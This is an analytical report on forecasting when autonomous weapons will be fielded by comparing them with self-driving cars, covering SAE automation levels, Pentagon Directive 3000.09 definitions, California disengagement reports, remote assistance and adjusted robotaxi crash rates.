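# Using the safety record of self-driving cars to forecast when autonomous weapons will be ready

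## What is being compared, and what "ready" means

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that software can drive with nobody at the wheel. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Companies have tested self-driving cars on American public roads since about 2009, and the testing has produced many public safety reports, crash counts, mileage totals and promises with target dates. Armed forces publish almost nothing comparable about their weapons, so some analysts have used the cars as evidence of how autonomous weapons will behave. A forecaster can also use the cars' record to estimate when the weapons will be ready.

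Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons do different jobs but share a technical problem. In both, software must use sensor data to identify what is around the machine, then act without a person checking first. A forecast based on this comparison needs definitions of both technologies and of "ready", which can refer to events more than forty years apart.

### How a self-driving car works

The driving software repeats a cycle of sensing, prediction and planning many times a second. Cameras, radar and, in most robotaxis, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply data to neural networks, programs that have learned from huge numbers of examples to pick out lanes, vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Robotaxi companies usually also load a detailed map of the streets. The law professor Kenneth Anderson explained in *Challenges for the U.S. Military in Designing and Deploying Self-Driving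 Vehicles* (2016) that such a map lets the software look for what has changed instead of building a picture of the street from scratch. The software then predicts where each moving object will be over the next few seconds, chooses a path and speed that fit the predictions and the traffic rules, and converts that plan into steering and braking.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The levels define who is responsible for which part of the driving, but don't measure how well the person or software drives. At Level 0 a person drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. Level 1 software either steers or controls the speed. Level 2 software does both, but the person must watch the road throughout and is still the driver. At Level 3 the software does all the driving in some conditions and the person may look away, but has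 to take over on request.

Level 4 removes that person. The software does all the driving without human supervision, and if something fails, it must bring the vehicle to a safe state without help from anyone aboard, for instance by pulling over. It has to do this only under set conditions, whereas Level 5 software would have to do it anywhere a competent person could drive.

Those operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the places, weather, speeds and situations that its makers designed the system for. A robotaxi's might be the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed, with no snow. The conditions matter to a forecaster because Level 4 covers a wide range of ability. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace can be Level 4, and so can a taxi in central San Francisco. A predicted date for "Level 4" therefore means little unless the forecaster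 states the conditions, and the same is true of forecasts for autonomous weapons.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). American debate mostly starts from the US Department of Defense's policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Under the Directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. The 2012 edition used the phrase "human operator". The 2023 edition dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, so the meaning did not change.

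A weapon can meet this definition even if it is designed to let an operator step in and stop an attack. The Department of Defense calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific target groups that an operator has picked. Its software may still find and rank candidates for the operator, and it may have terminal guidance, which steers the weapon onto the chosen target in the last part of its flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025 that fits the semi-autonomous category. Operators chose the target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue to impact after losing the radio link.

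The two classes are sometimes hard to tell apart. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered, and the drones would have to search the area for individual tanks. It is unclear under the present text whether an operator has "selected" those tanks.

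The Directive does not forbid autonomous weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made that point before the 2023 revision and added that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the policy. The Directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has no formal definition. Most new autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval.

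Congress included a section on notifying waivers under the Directive in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an updated Directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The same month, a Senate committee approved a draft bill that would put the human-judgment requirement into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. News coverage up to the start of December 2026 showed no sign of a new edition, though one may exist.

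A forecaster should write the 2023 wording into the question, because a new definition could move the date without any change in the weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes a broader definition. It would also count command software that chooses targets and directs other weapons against them, even if each of those weapons is a plain remote-controlled drone.

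### Why anyone uses cars to forecast weapons

Self-driving cars and newer autonomous weapons share much of their technology. Both need computer vision to classify objects, a way to predict what those objects will do next, and a planner that chooses a course of action. Both are also hard to test for reliability. Anderson listed cars, automated weapons and high-speed trading systems together as complex software whose reliability someone has to verify, and expected the US military to adapt civilian driving technology instead of inventing its own.

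According to the engineer Mary Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, the vast majority of AI in today's weapons still follows rules that people wrote by hand. Self-driving cars are therefore of little use for judging those systems, but they are relevant to the weapons now in development, whose software learns from data to recognise a target.

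The forecasting method behind the comparison goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster starts with a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, takes the spread of their outcomes as a first estimate, and only then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the new case. Kahneman liked to illustrate it with a school textbook that he and some colleagues were writing. The team expected to need about two years. One member, asked about similar teams, recalled that around 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and the textbook ended up taking eight years.

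The method would take past predictions about self-driving cars, measure how late they came true, and extend the timelines in current predictions about weapons accordingly. The car predictions are a weak reference class by the usual standards. There are many of them, but they concern one technology, mostly in one country, and the companies copied each other's optimism, so fifty predictions carry much less information than fifty independent projects would. Weapons and cars also belong in the same class only under a broader description, such as "machines that must perceive an uncontrolled environment and act in it without a person". The class is still used because the alternative has even less evidence behind it.

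Cummings's case rests mainly on the availability of crash data for self-driving cars. She flew fighters for the US Navy and now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University. In a February 2026 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, she argues that militaries are not open about how their AI performs, which leaves policymakers unable to judge where the dangers lie. Software in self-driving cars also makes decisions that can kill, but the US road-safety regulator requires companies to report crashes. The car data are far from perfect, and Cummings complains that the companies do not share what they learn with one another, as airlines did when automation entered the cockpit.

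She uses them to examine kinds of failure, sorting California crashes from 2023 into four groups. In half of the crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of the self-driving car. She attributes these to possible false detections, in which the car braked for an obstacle that was not there. A third involved unexpected actions by other road users, 10 per cent involved objects that the sensors missed, and 7 per cent came from bad plans. The developers had anticipated only the missed objects and the bad plans. The two larger groups became apparent after the cars were on real streets.

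The figure for false detections deserves some caution, because being hit from behind is only indirect evidence that a car braked for nothing. Cummings also compares such crashes as a share of all crashes, which is about 30 per cent for human drivers, and a car that seldom causes other kinds of crash will have a high share even if it brakes sensibly. The finding about anticipation does not depend on that figure and is more useful for forecasting. If the most common failures appear only in service, developers will spend some of the time between a successful demonstration and a dependable product discovering problems they had not planned for. Developers of weapons with learned perception should expect such a period too, and they will have fewer hours of ordinary operation in which to get through it.

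Cummings also argues that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, would make weapons even less predictable. Her evidence comes from tests of models from GPT-4's generation and earlier, including one that found 53 per cent accuracy on spatial reasoning, and is too old to support a claim about the models of late 2026. She recommends physical test ranges and common testing protocols but gives no dates, so using her comparison to make a forecast needs a separate justification.

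People in the industry draw the opposite lesson from the same cars. In a September 2023 opinion piece for C4ISRNET, Don Burnette, founder of the self-driving truck company Kodiak Robotics, and Joe Anderson, a retired lieutenant general, argued that companies with millions of miles behind them would deliver military autonomy faster. The US Army had spent years on convoys in which robot trucks follow a lead truck with a human driver, which means an enemy who disables the lead truck can strand the rest. Burnette and Anderson wrote that commercial developers had overtaken such projects in five years, and that passengers in several cities could already hail a taxi with no driver. They called it a myth that commercial systems need well-mapped roads and structured surroundings, arguing that American highways are as unpredictable as anything an Army vehicle faces. They also pointed to a 2022 pilot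 in which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Army tried commercial software in the Robot Combat Vehicle.

Burnette sells this technology, and he asserts the comparison between a highway and a battlefield without demonstrating it. But the mechanism he describes is real. The White House memorandum makes adapting commercial AI central to policy, so the military can use whatever the car companies have solved without another decade of research. If that is right, a forecaster who applies the cars' delays directly to weapons will predict too late a date, because weapons developers can start from the progress already made on cars.

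How much too late the forecast is depends on which part of the job is hard. Nearly all the uses that Burnette and Joe Anderson list are driving tasks: resupply, casualty evacuation, clearing routes, and moving air-defence equipment to forward positions. The software that keeps a truck on a track should transfer well to those. It helps much less with deciding whether the truck ahead is a legitimate target, and that decision makes a weapon autonomous under the Directive. So the industry argument shortens the estimate for robot vehicles in armies more than the estimate for autonomous weapons, though people regularly confuse the two.

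### Four meanings of "ready"

Predictions about when self-driving cars and autonomous weapons will be ready go wrong, or can't be checked, because "ready" can mean at least four things. A system is demonstrated when it works in a trial. It is unsupervised when it works without human control in a narrow set of conditions. It is fielded when the authorities have approved it and many units are in service. It is general when it works almost anywhere, which for a car means Level 5.

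Weapons reached some of these stages long before cars did. The US Navy has carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, on its ships since 1980. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it can search for incoming missiles, track them and fire by itself. The crew can stop it, so it counts as an operator-supervised weapon. The Israeli Harpy is a small unmanned aircraft that flies over an area and dives onto any radar transmitter it detects. According to Just Security, Harpy has had that ability since the early 1990s and is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

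Both systems work only in extremely narrow conditions, against targets that are easy to identify, either a fast object heading for the ship or a radar broadcasting its own position. Neither has to tell an armoured vehicle from a bus. They are comparable to driverless metro trains, which have carried passengers since the early 1980s and which nobody regards as self-driving cars, so they don't show that weapons are forty years ahead of cars. The weapons that resemble a robotaxi use learned machine vision to pick out targets on the ground, and their record is short and unclear.

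Russia's V2U, a drone that can circle in search of a target before it strikes, is the leading candidate for an autonomous weapon already in use. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous after it appeared in February 2025, and Just Security relays reports that it can find, choose and attack a target without an operator. Bondar and Mande at CSIS write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself and that the V2U comes closest, but a few pages later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can run a whole mission by themselves, but the company said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack, which makes them semi-autonomous in practice.

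| Meaning of "ready" | Self-driving cars | Older autonomous weapons (Phalanx, Harpy) | Weapons that recognise ground targets by learned vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Yes. Six vehicles finished a Pentagon-sponsored race through a mock town in 2007 | Yes, by the 1980s | Yes |
| Unsupervised in narrow conditions | Yes, from 2020, if remote help is acceptable | Yes. Phalanx from 1980, with a crew able to stop it; Harpy from the early 1990s | Disputed. Russia's V2U from 2025 |
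| Fielded: approved and in service in numbers | Yes, from some point between 2023 and 2025, with the same proviso | Yes, for decades | Disputed for Russia; no report of it for the United States |
| General: works almost anywhere | No | No | No |

Fielding is the best milestone of the four. Demonstrations are easy to stage, and their organisers choose the conditions. General ability may never arrive for either machine, and there is nothing to measure in the meantime. Unsupervised operation is a real technical threshold, but a single prototype on a test range can cross it. Fielding leaves evidence, and the Directive usefully defines a fielded weapon as one that is available for operational use or already in it, as opposed to one in tests, exercises or experiments.

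For cars, the milestone is a robotaxi service open to the public in several cities, with no driver in the vehicle. For weapons, the milestone is that the US armed forces have approved a weapon that uses learned machine perception to select targets on land, such as vehicles or people, and attacks them without an operator approving each one. They must also have fielded at least hundreds of these weapons, in places where the weapons may encounter things they must not attack. This definition excludes Phalanx, Harpy, and drones with terminal guidance whose targets a human has picked. The threshold of hundreds is arbitrary, but without some minimum, a single prototype rushed to the front would meet the definition.

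Restricting the milestone to the United States leaves out other countries, though one may well get there first and Russia perhaps has. But it makes an answer more likely to be checkable, because the Pentagon has a written definition and a formal approval step, whereas the evidence on Russia's V2U comes largely from its enemy in a war. Even a US deployment could stay unknown to the public for months or years. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed offensive weapons of this kind, but no official statement ruling it out either.

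### The dispute over remote helpers

There is serious disagreement about whether cars that need the remote help noted in the table count as self-driving. Robotaxis have no driver aboard, but their operators employ people in distant offices who can look through a car's cameras when the software runs into trouble. Cummings concludes that "there is no company today that operates an actual self-driving car". Every company depends on remote staff who either interpret a scene and tell the car what to do or, in some cases, drive it from a console. She argues that all self-driving is therefore human-assisted driving, so claims that AI drives better than people are false.

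In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) makes a similar argument from the history of the term "self-driving", which originally meant that a car had no driver on board and no remote driver sending it control inputs. Brooks has graded his own dated predictions every year since 2018, and he now keeps a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what was promised but rely on undisclosed human help.

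Brooks's best evidence is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and cars from Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, stopped and blocked intersections. Waymo explained three days later that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but may occasionally ask a human to confirm. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Brooks thinks the company did not have enough people on duty to answer them.

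The industry replies that such help is rare and that the car still does the driving. In C4ISRNET, Burnette and Joe Anderson list remote assistance among a driverless vehicle's fallbacks, along with stopping safely and pulling over. SAE's standard supports their terminology by separating remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes in real time, from remote assistance, in which the person gives information or advice while the software keeps driving. A car that receives remote assistance can still be Level 4. Waymo's explanation of the power cut also fits this description of remote assistance, and the company presents the confirmation requests as a precaution from the service's early days that it was already scaling back.

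How often the cars get help matters, but companies seldom publish the figure. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of Waymo's rival Cruise, said that remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time, or 12 to 24 minutes of a ten-hour shift. That is a small part of the driving, but presumably the hardest part. The advice can also be unsafe. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* reported in March 2026 that a Waymo operator told a car to turn left because the light looked yellow on the video feed, when it had already turned red.

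Cummings is right that people are part of the system, and the San Francisco jam shows what happens when there are too few of them. But her conclusion about safety goes too far. If cars with occasional remote help crash less often than human drivers, their passengers are safer, whoever deserves the credit. The help does, however, undermine any inference from the cars to a machine that would have to work without it.

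The choice between the two readings has a large effect on forecast dates. Suppose someone predicted on 1 January 2016 that the public would be able to ride in driverless taxis within four years. Waymo opened such a service in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. If that service counts as driverless, the event took about 4.8 years, and the delay ratio (the time a milestone actually took, divided by the time predicted) is 1.2. If remote help disqualifies it, the event had still not happened in early December 2026, almost eleven years after the prediction. The prediction is then open, meaning that its date has passed without the event, and its delay ratio is known only to exceed 2.7. At these ratios, a weapon that a military programme promises in five years would take six years under the lenient reading and more than thirteen, with no upper limit, under the strict one.

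Neither reading suits every weapon. The Directive allows for occasional help, since a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must either break off or get further input from an operator. The lenient reading is fair for a weapon whose software can refer difficult cases to a person over a dependable radio link, because it is in much the same position as a robotaxi. A robotaxi can ask for help at its hardest moment and still count as Level 4, but if a weapon asks whether to attack a particular vehicle and waits for the answer, a human has selected the target and the weapon is semi-autonomous for that attack.

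Many militaries want autonomous weapons because the link between a weapon and its human operator may fail. CSIS describes this link as the critical weakness that today's drones share, since jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. Cummings adds that weapons move too fast for a person to supervise them meaningfully even when the link works. For a weapon that must choose its targets alone, the comparable car is one that always operates without remote human help, and no company has put such a car into service. Robotaxi launch dates can therefore give only a minimum for how long such a weapon will take.

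## Reading disengagement reports

Claims Journal reported in early 2020 that counts of disengagements were the only standardised measure of self-driving technology available to the American public. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes over during testing because of a failure or a concern. California collected these counts from every company testing on its roads, along with the miles driven. Dividing miles by disengagements gives one figure per company per year, which should rise as the software improves. Extending that figure's trend into the future gives a date decades after driverless taxis actually opened to the public.

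### What companies had to report

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) introduced the requirement to report disengagements in 2014, and it applied to every company with a testing permit. Reports were due each 1 January and covered the 12 months to the end of November. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition of a disengagement, which covered two main situations, where either the technology had detected a failure or safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately.

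For each event, the company gave the date, the vehicle, the type of road, who or what ended the automated driving, and a description of the cause. The DMV supplied no list of causes to choose from, and companies mostly reused stock phrases. Khan, LeMaster and Najm found only 238 distinct descriptions among the 8,216 disengagements reported for 2022 (*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a 2024 study for the US Department of Transportation).

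The rule excluded much of the companies' driving. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they did not have to report disengagements in simulation, on private roads, during testing in other states or in any system below SAE Level 3. That last exclusion covers Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which is Level 2. The largest omission was commercial robotaxi service, which requires a deployment permit in California. Companies did not have to report disengagements that occurred while driving under that permit.

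### The figures for Waymo, Zoox and Nuro

Waymo has the longest useful series. The table omits 2022 and 2024.

| Reporting year | Waymo's test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 352,000 | about 63 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 1.4 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | about 290 | about 8,000 |
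| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from a blog post by Waymo (2019), and those for 2019 and 2020 from The Robot Report, a trade publication. The 2023 average counts only miles with a safety driver aboard, so it excludes another 1.2 million test miles that Waymo drove that year with nobody at the wheel (The Robot Report, *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023*, 2024).

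Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, averaged 1,596 miles per disengagement in 2019, 1,627 in 2020, 177,602 in 2023 and 60,682 in 2025. Nuro, whose software is meant to drive a robotaxi for Uber, averaged 2,022 miles in 2019, 5,034 in 2020, 2,044 in 2024 and 646 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 figures appear in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes Uber's plans. The release also reports that Waymo and Zoox both did better in 2025 than in 2024.

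Some of these averages depend on very few events. Zoox had four disengagements in 710,409 miles in 2023. If disengagements happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true average is about 69,000 to 650,000 miles per disengagement. For 2025, when it had 20 disengagements, the interval is about 39,000 to 99,000 miles. The intervals overlap, so chance may explain part of Zoox's apparent decline. AutoX, a Chinese company, came first in California in 2021 with an average based on a single disengagement in 50,100 miles. A second would have halved that average, as the analyst James Jeffs noted in a blog post quoted by Choi in *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts*.

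### The naive forecast

Someone who takes Waymo's figures at face value might ask when its cars will go as far between disengagements as a person goes between crashes. In a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the human benchmark is one police-reportable crash per 246,000 miles. This is the crash rate expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

The calculation has two steps. Waymo's average rose from 11,017 miles in 2018 to 19,234 in 2025, so the yearly growth rate is

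(19,234 ÷ 11,017)^(1/7) − 1 ≈ 0.083, or about 8 per cent.

At that pace, the number of years needed to get from 19,234 to 246,000 miles is

ln(246,000 ÷ 19,234) ÷ ln(1.083) ≈ 32,

which gives a date of about 2057. Yet Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

Changing the years of the comparison changes the answer completely:

| Years compared | Yearly change in Waymo's average | Date at which it reaches 246,000 miles |
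|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | up 75% | 2024 |
| 2021 to 2025 | up about 25% | about 2037 |
| 2018 to 2025 | up 8% | 2057 |
| 2020 to 2025 | down 8% | never |

A forecaster in early 2021 would have used something like the first row and looked far-sighted, for reasons that had little to do with the method. The forecast depends just as much on which human benchmark is chosen. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the self-driving consultant Brad Templeton estimated that human drivers have roughly one minor "ding" per 100,000 miles and one accident reported to the police per 500,000. With 8 per cent growth, those benchmarks give forecasts of 2046 and 2066.

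The Phoenix launch shows that a company can reach the milestone with a disengagement figure far below the naive forecast's threshold. Waymo's California average in the year of the launch was about 30,000 miles per disengagement, an eighth of that threshold. The launch does not prove that Waymo's cars were as safe as human drivers in 2020, which would have to be judged from crash data.

### Why the extrapolation fails

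The forecast treats a disengagement as a crash, but hardly any disengagements would have led to one. Waymo tests this by simulation. Its engineers take the car's position, speed and sensor data from the moment the driver took over, run the same version of the software for a few simulated seconds, and check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded path of anything else.

An overlap in the simulation does not prove that there would have been a crash, because other people might have reacted. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and keeps going. The car behind never brakes in the recording, so in the simulation it hits the slower Waymo. In reality, its driver would probably have braked. In such cases, Waymo replaces the recorded movement with a model of how people respond to a hazard and runs the simulation again.

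With this method, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, found no contact in more than 99.9 per cent of disengagements. They studied 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers in the Phoenix area in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. They counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones, together about one per 130,000 miles, and some were as slight as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. All of them worked for Waymo and used the company's own models of human behaviour, and they describe such simulations as informative but not definitive. An independent analysis of California's first year of data, cited in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), also found few accidents relative to disengagements, one for every 178.

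The Phoenix paper also shows how much a disengagement rate depends on what the company chooses to count. If 29 simulated contacts are less than 0.1 per cent of disengagements, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles or so. Waymo's California report for the same year gives a rate of one every 13,219 miles. Different roads explain some of that gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions. Schwall and colleagues counted every time the automated mode ended for any reason, whereas the California rule was narrower.

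According to Khan and colleagues, each company also applied its own definition of a reportable disengagement under the California rule, and Waymo left out those where its simulation showed that nothing bad would have happened. Safety drivers started 89 per cent of the disengagements reported for 2022 and 84 per cent of those for 2023. Many took over out of caution, because their instructions were to do so if they had any doubt. A company that trains its drivers to take over readily and reports every disengagement will look worse than one that does neither.

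Apple's average distance between disengagements rose from about one mile in 2018 to 118 in 2019, and it is hard to believe that its software became a hundred times better in a year. For 2022, Apple filed almost three-quarters of California's disengagement reports, roughly one for every 21 miles it drove. More worryingly, Cruise reported no disengagements in more than 2.6 million test miles in the 2023 reporting year. California suspended its permits in October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

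Harder roads can also hide improvement. Waymo's average distance between disengagements fell from about 30,000 miles in 2020 to about 8,000 in 2021, when it greatly increased its testing in San Francisco. In the blog post Choi quotes, Jeffs suggested that the city's dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians were responsible, though he called this speculation. His explanation fits what Waymo wrote in 2019, that it actively sought out places that would challenge its cars and that new territory would bring new disengagements. Within months of the bad 2021 figures, Waymo had permission to charge passengers for rides in San Francisco. A company that moves to a harder city whenever it masters an easier one could keep improving while its disengagement rate stays flat.

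Disengagement reports also omit the best driving. Once the software is good enough for commercial service on a set of streets, the company gets a deployment permit and its driving there no longer counts. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly, while its disengagement report for 2025 covers 3.3 million. The remaining test miles disproportionately involve new vehicles, software and places. Changes in who is testing also make the state's totals unreliable. Test miles fell from 9.1 million in the 2023 report to 4.5 million in the 2024 report, and the end of Cruise's driverless testing accounts for a little under half of the drop.

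### The state's warning, and the rules of April 2026

The DMV never endorsed this use of its data. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) cautioned that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another", or to support broad conclusions about what the technology can do. Companies also objected, but not consistently. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt of Cruise called it a myth that disengagements indicate readiness for commercial service, yet a year later Cruise was advertising its average of 28,520 miles per disengagement. Jim McPherson, an autonomous-vehicle lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid and others disingenuous, since companies could have explained each event more fully.

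On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted regulations that abolish the disengagement report. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explained that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report four other things, besides crashes:

- System failures. These are malfunctions that stop the software from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company must report each case in which a test driver took over because of one.
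- Immobilisations. A driverless car has stopped in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, either on the spot or remotely. The company must state how long it was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.
- Hard braking. This means braking at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second, with a loss of at least 3 metres per second in speed. It applies on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more, and only to vehicles under testing permits.
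- Miles travelled, in testing and in commercial service.

These measures fix some of the old faults. A car's computer can record the braking threshold as a physical quantity, so reporting depends less on a safety driver's nerves or a company's judgement. The mileage and immobilisation figures now cover commercial service, so they again include the best driving.

However, the system-failure measure may be a step backwards. Industry asked for the measure, which excludes precautionary takeovers by design. Many of the driving software's mistakes involve no malfunction. For example, the software may misjudge what another driver will do even though the sensors and computers are working properly. Khan and colleagues found that prediction errors were the most common known cause of disengagements in 2022 and 2023, at 24 per cent, followed by planning errors at 21 per cent. They also cite a study of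 the 2021 reports in which such limitations caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. Whether these mistakes will count as system failures depends on how companies read the definition.

The series of disengagement rates probably ends with the 2025 figures. Forecasters cannot extend it with rates of hard braking, because there is no sound way to convert one into the other.

### The case for counting interventions

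The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicts that in the decade to 2036 the "key metric will be human intervention rate as that will determine profitability". He thinks the future of self-driving cars in the United States depends on Waymo and Zoox, and that both could still fail.

His argument is economic, and simple arithmetic supports it. If a robotaxi needs remote help 3 per cent of the time, the middle of the range that Vogt gave for Cruise, then a fleet of 1,000 keeps 30 people busy on average. At 0.3 per cent, it keeps three busy. Operators need more staff than the average, because cars can all need help at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut, when Brooks estimates that Waymo had perhaps 1,000 vehicles out. Cars also need help in person, and Waymo pays gig workers around $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

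Brooks therefore wants to measure something different from what California measured. A disengagement is a test driver's decision during development, while his intervention rate concerns paid service with nobody in the driving seat. The new rules will not fully reveal that rate, because they count an immobilisation only if someone has to retrieve or drive the car. A car that waits for a remote worker's advice and then drives on by itself apparently does not count, however long it blocked the road.

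Test disengagements still have some value because they are far more frequent than crashes, so they can show a change in the software long before crash counts can. Reliability researchers still use them. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) includes a cleaned set of events from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, dated to the day and matched with mileage. Researchers can use such data to compare the same company's vehicles over a year or two, on the same roads and under the same reporting policy. Very large gaps between companies also deserve attention, despite the DMV's warning. Zoox went 94 times as far as Nuro between disengagements in 2025, and differences in streets and definitions would have to be enormous to explain all of that. Nuro's fall from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646 in a year is weaker evidence, since a new vehicle or a more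 cautious policy could have caused it.

### Takeovers and aborted runs in weapons trials

The military counterparts of a disengagement are the operator takeover, in which a person overrides the weapon's software during a trial, and the aborted run, in which the weapon or its operator breaks off before the attack is complete. No armed force is known to publish regular records of either that resemble California's disengagement reports. The Pentagon's operational test office issues an annual report on major programmes, and government auditors and manufacturers describe particular trials. These accounts may include a success rate or mention an operator stepping in, but they are unlikely to provide a consistent yearly count of takeovers or aborted runs.

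The lesson from the cars is to ask what would have happened without each abort. Suppose a manufacturer announces that its drone completed 36 of 40 attack runs without help. In one of the other four, the software broke off because a civilian lorry had driven into the target area. In another, the operator stopped the run because the radio link had failed. In the last two, the operator intervened because the drone had turned towards the wrong vehicle. The headline success rate is 90 per cent, but the first abort was a success for the software, and the second was unrelated to its judgement. The last two runs would have ended in wrongful engagements, attacks on something that the weapon should not have attacked, and the relevant figure for readiness is the rate of these, 2 in 40.

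A low takeover rate can also mean that operators missed errors. A safety driver sits in the car and sees the same street as the software, but a drone operator may have only a delayed, grainy picture and may let a wrong choice pass. Unlike on public roads, the organisers of a trial on a test range place the targets and know what each one is, so they can score every choice the software makes, including those that no operator questioned. A published trial that reports errors against known targets is much more useful than one that reports only how often people stepped in.

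Forecasters should also check whether the test conditions changed. If takeovers become rarer while the targets, decoys, weather and rules for intervening stay the same, the software is probably improving. If takeovers become more frequent after a programme moves from open desert to a mock town, the programme may be ahead of schedule, as Waymo was when its figures worsened sharply in San Francisco. Neither trend shows when the weapon will be ready. Waymo's decision to carry the public without safety drivers was a far better sign of readiness than its disengagement rate, and the comparable event for a weapon is approval to select targets in the field without an operator's consent to each attack.

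## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Crashes measure safety more directly than disengagements do, and the US road-safety regulator has collected reports of them since 2021. The raw reports can't be compared directly with human crash statistics, because the two are counted differently. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) corrected for the differences and found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers. Without the correction, the cars' crash rate looks almost twice as high as the human rate. Between July 2021 and December 2024, they had 372 reported crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles, while police recorded 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas.

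### The steps of a fair comparison

A fair comparison requires crash data from people driving on the same streets as the self-driving cars. Waymo estimates that people have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the Phoenix streets where its cars operate and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would be wrong for both cities. Researchers therefore use human data from the same cities and types of road. Waymo also weights each part of a city by how much its cars drive there.

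The two rates must also count the same thing. When two cars collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and a robotaxi company's record counts its own vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first figure makes the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

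Another step is to apply the same reporting threshold to human drivers and robotaxis. In most places, drivers have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage. Until 2025, robotaxi companies had to report any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

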